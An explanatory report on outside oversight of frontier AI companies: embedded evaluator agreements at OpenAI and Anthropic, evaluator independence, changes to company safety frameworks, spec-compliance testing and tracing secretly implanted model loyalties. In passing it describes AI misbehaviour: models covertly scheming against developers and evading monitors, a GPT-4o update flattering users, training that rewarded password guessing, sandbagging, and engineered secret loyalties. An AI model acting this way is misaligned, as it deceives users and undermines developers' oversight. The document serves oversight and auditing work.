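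Three days later, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommended continuous assessment, a detailed public report at least every quarter, and a clear route for escalating urgent concerns. It suggested starting with how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned with their developers' intentions.

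### Testing one claim at a time

Evaluators with employee-like access still need to know what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. The principles cover only scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer, and Apollo calls them a minimal starting point.

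Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

- training didn't reward the model for subverting its developer;
- strong tests found no tendency to do so;
- the model never attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

This approach makes it harder for a company to answer a bad finding with vague assurances. An evaluator can disprove the third claim, for example, by finding a single attempt in the logs. Verifying it is much harder, because an evaluator who finds nothing might have missed an attempt, or the logs might be incomplete. The fourth claim therefore matters a great deal, and an evaluator can test it with staged attempts.

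All four claims are about models, so an evaluator who checked only those claims would have no reason to ask whether a manager had overruled a safety team or whether the company had moved computing power away from safety work. To cover corruption and value drift, developers would also have to make claims about their own conduct, such as "we have told the board about every failed safety test since January".

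### The negotiations over publication

By October, the companies and the evaluators were negotiating over what the promises meant. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would take what they learned to a rival.

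These fears are reasonable, because an evaluator who spends four months beside a company's researchers will learn which training methods work and will still know them when moving to the next company. But the same facts often bear on safety. Another person with knowledge of the companies' past dealings said that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. METR's study of Anthropic, which was heavily redacted, is an example.

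One measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators as they worked. That might stop an evaluator from copying a file, but an engineer is less likely to mention a skipped test while a colleague is listening. An observer could watch the screens but leave the room during interviews.

Another proposal was to forbid evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would limit leaks, but it would also use up the small supply of qualified people faster. It could also prevent comparisons like METR's study of four companies in the same month, unless the rule applied only to individuals and an organisation could send a separate team to each company.

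### OpenAI's first agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had earlier argued in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that outsiders help protect it from "self-confirmation", the risk that its staff find what they expect to find.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to test its four claims, and will publish two reports. The first will cover what training rewarded, and the second will cover tests, internal use and whether monitors would notice subversion (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

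METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also tentatively agreed on another test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which METR and Redwood Research had already found gaps.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is spending six weeks on OpenAI's premises from early December to examine how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The two organizations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

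Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. It probably is by the definitions used for audits elsewhere, because Goodfire's job is to help fix the models. That work is valuable, but it is different from telling the public whether the models are safe.

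The table compares the pledges and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions with the two agreements that have the most detailed public terms. For Anthropic, it uses METR's study of the company's research speed, which began a month before the pledges. A dash marks a point that press accounts of the pledges don't mention.

| Term | Amodei's and Altman's pledges | AI Evaluator Forum | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
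|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" | Equal to that of senior risk staff | A handful of models; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | Internal data; private risk report; about 15 interviews |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The company | The company, from independent groups | OpenAI, which also approves each person | OpenAI | Anthropic |
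| Editorial control | Evaluator | Evaluator | Transluce, but no published results on internal-only models | Apollo, with limits on using what staff say | METR, subject to redaction |
| Redaction | Under negotiation in October | For a limited time, to protect a few listed interests | OpenAI may request it for any non-public information | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Anthropic could remove anything non-public |
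| Access to the board | — | Prompt and unfiltered | Full report to the safety committee; can raise concerns there directly | Common OpenAI procedure for disputes | Not part of the published terms |
| Payment | — | Allowed if it doesn't depend on findings | None, apart from computing and workspace | Apollo's general policy is to charge a market rate | None, apart from free use of models |

### How far the agreements fall short

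Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable to" an employee's. It can ask for more during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals, which should at least make refusals embarrassing for OpenAI.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because staff "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI's Lama Ahmad responded to such criticism by saying that assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools its researchers use. The company also says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the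 relationships over time.

On the scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Transluce's six weeks of access to a few models was mostly level 1, although the training transcripts and safety documents are more typical of level 2. Apollo's four months of work came closer to level 2. But a level 2 auditor would also see how the company allocates its computing power and who approved each release, and would interview people in security, policy and product teams. METR's study of Anthropic had some of these features, but Anthropic dropped the planned check on computing.

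Regular access to internal messages about safety belongs at level 3. Taken literally, Altman's promise would have given evaluators some of the access that specialists had considered out of reach in January. But the obstacle to reading Slack isn't technical. Anthropic let one of its own models read many Slack channels when it reviewed a system card. An outsider could read selected channels on a company computer, with customers' data removed, and learn much more about how staff make decisions than from official documents.

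If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must also involve the company before discussing anything of substance. An engineer who wanted to report that a team hid a failed test would therefore have to let OpenAI know about the conversation or stay silent, and OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers gives staff a reason not to speak. Evaluators can ask to talk to more staff, but that doesn't help an engineer who wants to remain anonymous to managers.

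Even after an approved conversation, Apollo can publish what it heard only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken claims by employees. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can report a refusal to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing but not whether it was serious.

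The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models may be the most important restriction, because the public has no other way to examine these models. One of them was behind the Hugging Face breach.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take concerns directly to the committee if talking to executives doesn't help. This will keep the company's own leadership better informed, even if deployers and the public gain less.

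Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but he insists that the agreements don't fulfil Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented them as meeting a voluntary White House accord and didn't mention the commitment. This is a small case of value drift, and it was easy to spot because Altman had made the commitment publicly only two months earlier.

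### The dispute over independence

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter refers to a more detailed standard, AEF-1. METR and others had already begun using it, and Transluce will follow it when describing its conditions at OpenAI. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the standard has many gaps.

Bak-Coleman argued in a post that the forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their charitable foundations and staff who move between evaluators and companies. People involved in the project referred him to AEF-1 in response. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) reports that he read all 19 pages of AEF-1 and was not reassured.

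One of his objections is to AEF-1's employment question, which asks whether an evaluator's staff "simultaneously work" for the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, or has a job offer from it for next month, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

He gives three examples. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR's form recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Another METR contributor had worked at OpenAI and then helped with a report that evaluated OpenAI among others, and the form didn't mention the earlier job. A former OpenAI consultant, credited on the system card for its model GPT-4o, later coauthored a Transluce study that included the model.

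Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. His example is Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and is now assessing OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't forbid the assessment. No evidence suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

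Goodfire's incentives may conflict. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm that might one day sell itself to its client has a reason to stay on good terms. Part-ownership by the client's competitor gives it a reason to find faults, and the two incentives wouldn't reliably cancel out.

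Some of his other complaints are about influences that are hard to record on a form. Donors to evaluators may own undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and evaluators want companies to invite them back, which could affect what they write.

### How serious are the ties?

The METR case is less damning than it looks from the form alone, because METR disclosed the job talks and its precautions elsewhere in the same report. But a standard also has to work for evaluators who disclose less. A question about job talks and employment in the past few years would add two lines to the form.

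Evaluators also have their own safeguards. Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company, refuses pay that depends on the outcome, and accepts no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It does ask those companies for a market-rate fee, because it thinks evaluators should earn a fair income from their work. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot.

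Neither charging a fee nor working for free makes an evaluator fully independent. Apollo's client can hire another evaluator. Transluce charges no fee, but it still needs OpenAI's permission for the fuller assessment in 2027, and a group that works for free needs donors. Having an outside body assign evaluators, as California's AB 1 proposes, and paying them from a pooled fund would address these problems better than a longer disclosure form.

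Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "clearly captured", but his examples show only that ties exist, not that any tie changed a finding. METR's reviews embarrassed Anthropic by revealing that the company's private estimate was less reassuring than its public one. Still, an evaluator hoping for a job would be unlikely to fake a number but might leave a question unasked or soften a sentence, and outsiders would rarely be able to tell.

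Banning everyone with recent ties would exclude many of the few people who understand how frontier models are trained, because they learned it at these companies. Evaluation teams could borrow a compromise from medicine. When American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, those with a relevant business tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, a former OpenAI employee could explain the company's systems to an evaluation team and leave the conclusions to others.

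*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes somewhat stricter rules. At level 2, people would have to wait before moving between companies and auditors, and auditors would need several sources of income. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. The paper also proposes a body, modelled on the American accounting overseer, that would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Its members would face the same questions about jobs and donors, so they would need to publish their own ties too.

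### The government's own testers

A government laboratory is an obvious alternative because it doesn't need a company's fee. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the center's parent institute is now acting director.

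In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

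Both sides could be right, since an agency can gain money and lose independence at the same time. The critics' fear is hard to dismiss because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Congress began asking why in August. Scientists outside the centre can no longer compare its results with other tests or ask about a surprising change, so they can't tell an honest finding from a suppressed one.

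The White House told the Associated Press that President Trump had set up a new task force and commissioned a report on AI risks, but did not answer specific questions about the centre. In September, Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, without explaining how the government would check their compliance. If the centre doesn't check it publicly, that work will fall mostly to evaluators the companies have chosen.

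### When access becomes evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a useful warning about all these arrangements. An evaluator can have a desk and laptop at the company and thousands of transcripts, and still learn nothing that would change anyone's mind. The auditors in the sandbagging game misjudged most of the models even though they had the models' weights.

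Access produces evidence when an evaluator asks a question whose answer could go against the company, uses a method that would probably find the problem if it existed, and can report the result. METR's project on OpenAI's largest training run looks promising on the choice of question, because METR decides what to search for within the run. METR might check its method by running it on transcripts with planted faults. Whether it can report the result depends on the redactions.

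The requests that OpenAI declined are especially important to a bank or hospital reading the reports. If Transluce asked for 20 further sets of transcripts and received 18, its conclusions would probably rest on a fair sample, but if it received only three, a reader would want to know who picked them. Transluce's six weeks should end in mid-January 2027, and its report may be the first to show publicly how OpenAI handled such requests.

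## Comparisons over time: detecting departure from stated values

An evaluator who spends six weeks inside a company sees only how it behaves during that time. To notice value drift, someone has to compare the company with earlier records of it. The easiest records to get are its safety framework and its published description of how its models should behave.

Outsiders should keep their own copies of company documents, because Zhu found companies that had replaced a file without changing its web address. ConductAtlas (2026) tracks company policy pages and stores each version with the time and a hash, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes if any character changes. A person still has to judge which edits matter. In August 2026, ConductAtlas detected a change to OpenAI's page about its Frontier Governance Framework, but the only difference was a new featured article.

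### Four commitments that changed

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July, as current. OpenAI issued the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and was rewriting it again by August 2026. The table compares four commitments in these documents with their earlier versions.

| Commitment | Earlier version | Later version |
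|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pausing | 2023 to 2025: no training or deployment of dangerous models without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | 2026: strong safeguards become a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
| Anthropic: AI that does AI research | 2025: if a model can do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher, the company must show in writing that the risk is acceptable | 2026: the threshold is a model that can replace all research staff, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress; the written argument becomes a recommendation |
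| OpenAI: limit on release | 2023: no release above "medium" risk | 2025: "high" is allowed with adequate safeguards; "critical" is possible if a rival has released something similar |
| OpenAI: persuasion | 2023: one of the severe risks that the company tracks | 2025: left to the terms of service and to monitoring of use |

Anthropic weakened its pause pledge in stages. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy let the company loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers kept treating the pledge as binding until the company dropped it in February 2026.

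Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping it: its tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and no company could meet the strictest security standard alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused by themselves, the least careful ones would set the pace. GovAI accepted this last argument and thought honesty about limits was better than a promise nobody would keep. But it warned that the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse.

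GovAI had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anyone judging Anthropic by its revised policy alone would probably not have predicted this. The pause is narrower than the old pledge, which also covered training, and Anthropic can end it without breaking a written promise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and so far Anthropic's pause is voluntary.

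OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 release rules are hard to compare, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the 2025 levels describe what a model can do without them. Fortune (2025) reported the new rule as a clear loosening, but a "high" model with good safeguards might have passed under both. The clause about rivals is a more obvious loosening. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better", partly because it covered misaligned models in internal use, but criticized it as not much of a commitment because it was too vague about how well safeguards must work.

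OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying it didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the old "critical" level had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The subject has since partly returned in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), which has a section on harmful manipulation. A reader who followed only the Preparedness Framework would have missed it, so a proper comparison has to cover all of a company's safety documents.

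### Drift, learning or competition

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic's new policy no longer contained that threshold.

This looks like a company moving a threshold just before its models crossed it. But Anthropic may have moved the threshold because nobody could tell where it was, and it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Fear of falling behind rivals could also explain the timing. The published texts are consistent with all three explanations, so an investigator would need internal records to choose between them.

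| Explanation | What internal records should show |
|---|---|
| Learning | Staff reported that the old rule didn't work before it became expensive to follow; the evidence is older than the new wording |
| Competition | Leaders discussed rivals' progress before they decided; the company planned to restore the rule if rivals adopted it |
| Drift | Managers made exceptions before the rule changed; a launch date or a cost dominated the discussion; someone wrote the reasons after the decision |

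A revision may well have more than one cause. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and extended the interval to six months. It said that the delay had improved the tests and that a longer interval would prevent rushed ones. A sceptic would say the company broke a rule and then relaxed it. The test records could help by showing whether later rounds were more thorough.

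Anthropic disclosed this lapse itself, and also disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A company trying to hide a decline would be unlikely to volunteer this. Anthropic's current policy also promises an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. This review should catch a missed deadline, but Anthropic limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer does not have to check whether the procedures themselves have become weaker.

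Critics and companies also tend to choose the comparisons that suit them. In October 2026, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things he thought were inconsistent with Anthropic's cautious image, including the February rewrite of the policy. Amodei, the chief executive, replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as supporting SB 53 and delaying Mythos. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's items better but defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility.

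Both lists may be accurate, but neither can show whether the company has drifted from its stated values. To detect drift, someone would have to set the measures in advance and report them every year, whatever the results. These might be the share of computing used for safety, the number of exceptions to the policy, and the days of outside testing before each release. Anthropic (2026) now plans to publish a yearly Public Benefit Report that assesses the company against its charter. If it keeps the same criteria, readers will be able to compare the reports, but the company will still be assessing itself.

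### A check that found nothing

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, and the company uses the text in training. In February 2026, Anthropic also set a public, non-binding goal of keeping the published constitution current and checking a representative sample of training data and rewards against it. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the successive wordings of this goal.

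At first, Anthropic planned to update the public text of its constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change. In July it specified that the 90 days would start when it deployed a model trained on the new text, inside or outside the company, and called this a clarification. Anthropic could therefore train a model on a changed constitution for months before the 90 days began.

On 19 October the company retired the goal. It reported that the check on training data had found nothing that other reviews weren't already catching, that a recent repeat had again found nothing, and that it no longer ran the check routinely. It also admitted testing its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic's current roadmap (2026) still lists "other measures for upholding Claude's Constitution" among the achievements it expects by the time AI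 can automate research, perhaps early in 2027.

A check may find nothing because it is redundant, which is a sensible reason to stop it, or because it is bad at finding problems. The published explanation doesn't rule out the second possibility. An inspector could test for it by adding 50 examples that conflict with the constitution to a copy of the sample, then counting how many the retired check and the remaining reviews each catch. The inspector should also ask whether the check covered the faulty desktop exercises that rewarded Claude for guessing passwords. If it did and passed them, the check was weak rather than redundant.

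Anthropic deserves credit for keeping an archive that lets people ask these questions. Most companies publish no comparable goals, so outsiders cannot tell when a company abandons one.

### Testing models against the published text

A company can keep its statement of values unchanged while its models depart from it. OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution is its Model Spec, first published in 2024, which covers matters such as whose instructions a model should follow and when it should refuse. It told models not to flatter users, but in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. It later explained that the tests it did run before launch had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

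*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a later, more systematic attempt to test models against these documents. It broke developers' published guidelines into more than 100 statements, used an AI model to write questions testing each one, and put the questions to 16 models from six developers. The developers' own models then judged whether the answers complied. The study found compliance gaps of up to 20% between developers. Using a company's own model as judge makes it hard for the company to dismiss a bad result, but the judge may share the blind spots of the model it is judging.

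A change in a model's answers can look like a departure from its developer's stated values when the document stating those values permits opposite answers. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 questions that forced a choice between two legitimate values, such as helping a business make money and treating people fairly. The answers of 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI differed significantly in over 70,000 cases. On questions where five OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another, frequent violations of OpenAI's Model Spec were 5 to 13 times as common as on other questions, but the AI models judging compliance often disagreed about what counted as a violation.

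Both studies compared many models at about the same time. To detect drift, someone would have to repeat the same test on each new version and compare each edition of the guidelines with the last. Without the second comparison, a developer could change the guidelines to match what its models already do and get a perfect score. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* asks how and when Anthropic will amend the constitution, which matters for the same reason.

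An outsider should also check which models the text covers. *Claude's Constitution* applies to Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Testing Claude as sold to a bank therefore reveals little about a model that Anthropic built for another purpose. Anthropic may also train on unpublished guidelines, as long as they are consistent with the constitution.

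### What repeated tests can detect

Suppose the bank from the earlier example puts the same 500 questions to each new version of the model behind its loan assistant. The old version gives 10 unacceptable answers and the new one gives 20. The failure rate has doubled, from 2% to 4%, but two equally good versions would differ by at least this much by chance about one time in 16. With 2,000 questions and the same failure rates, that chance falls to about one in 5,000. A small bank may not be able to afford to have 2,000 answers judged.

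The choice of baseline matters as much as the number of questions. If the bank accepts any version whose failure rate is at most half a percentage point higher than the previous version's, the rate could rise from 2% to 6% over eight versions that all pass. The bank should therefore also compare each version with the first one it approved. Policies can weaken in the same way, as Anthropic's pause pledge did over three stages.

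Even a large test will miss behaviour that its questions don't trigger, such as a narrow secret loyalty. Some questions in the bank should stay private so that the developer can't train on them. If an AI model judges the answers, the same model needs to judge later answers too, or the new judge needs to mark the old answers again.

The old version of a model may no longer be available by the time someone becomes suspicious. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for as long as the company exists. That would let Anthropic repeat a test on an old model, but it did not promise to let outsiders do so.

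### Tracing a secret change

Repeated tests can show that a model has changed but not who changed it. Suppose an engineer adds a few hundred examples to the training data that teach the model to favour a certain investor. An inspector who suspects this could trace it in four steps:

1. Find when the behaviour began, by testing the snapshots that the developer saved during training. If there are 64 snapshots and the behaviour persists once it starts, testing the middle one and discarding half each time takes only six rounds.
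2. List the data that the developer added between the last snapshot without the behaviour and the first one with it, and look for files whose origin nobody can explain.
3. Compare those files with the approvals, to see whether someone added them without permission or altered them afterwards.
4. Use the access logs to find out which accounts opened or changed the files.

The first step works only if the inspector knows what behaviour to look for. Otherwise the search has to start with the data, which is one reason training data was so useful to the auditors in the hidden-objective game. In both cases the inspector would want to retrain a small model with and without the suspicious files to check that they cause the behaviour.

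Few of these records are available to outsiders now.

| Record | What the law provides | What companies provide voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Origins of training data | EU: general sources, to the AI Office on request; a public summary | Apollo sees selected training data at OpenAI |
| Approvals of changes to data and rewards | No specific duty; Illinois auditors may see some from 2028, if the company's framework covers them | Anthropic plans central records by January 2027, for its own use |
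| Access logs | No specific duty | Part of the same plan at Anthropic |
| Earlier model versions and training snapshots | EU Code: ten years of documentation, but not the models | Anthropic keeps the weights of released models |
| Proof that the model in use is the one that passed the tests | No specific duty | Anthropic has a working prototype |

The European Commission could request most of these under its general powers, if the developer had kept them and the AI Office knew what to ask for.

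The prototype in the last row is meant to detect a different problem, where someone swaps or alters the model after the tests. It checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic has also begun signing all text that passes between its models and its internal systems, and this has caught one harmless fault so far. Such checks would expose an altered model, but not one that already had a secret loyalty when the company approved it.

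Anthropic's plan for central records is the most relevant to corruption. The company wants to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and for training data that conflicts with the constitution. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. Outside reviewers could test that claim much better with these logs than with the report alone, but Anthropic doesn't promise in its roadmap to show them to anyone outside the company.

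Anthropic has been less ambitious about protecting against insiders in the past. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic described the revision as minor. Its 2026 policy recommends that the industry apply controls to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", but Anthropic doesn't commit to doing so unilaterally.

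Those controls are essential because the person with the most to gain from a secret loyalty may also be able to edit the logs. A developer could reduce this risk by sending a hash of its logs and data lists to a regulator every day. The hash would not reveal the contents, but an inspector who later read the records could use it to check that nobody had changed them since. To detect an entry that was false from the start, the inspector would also need a record the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's account of how much computing each training run used.
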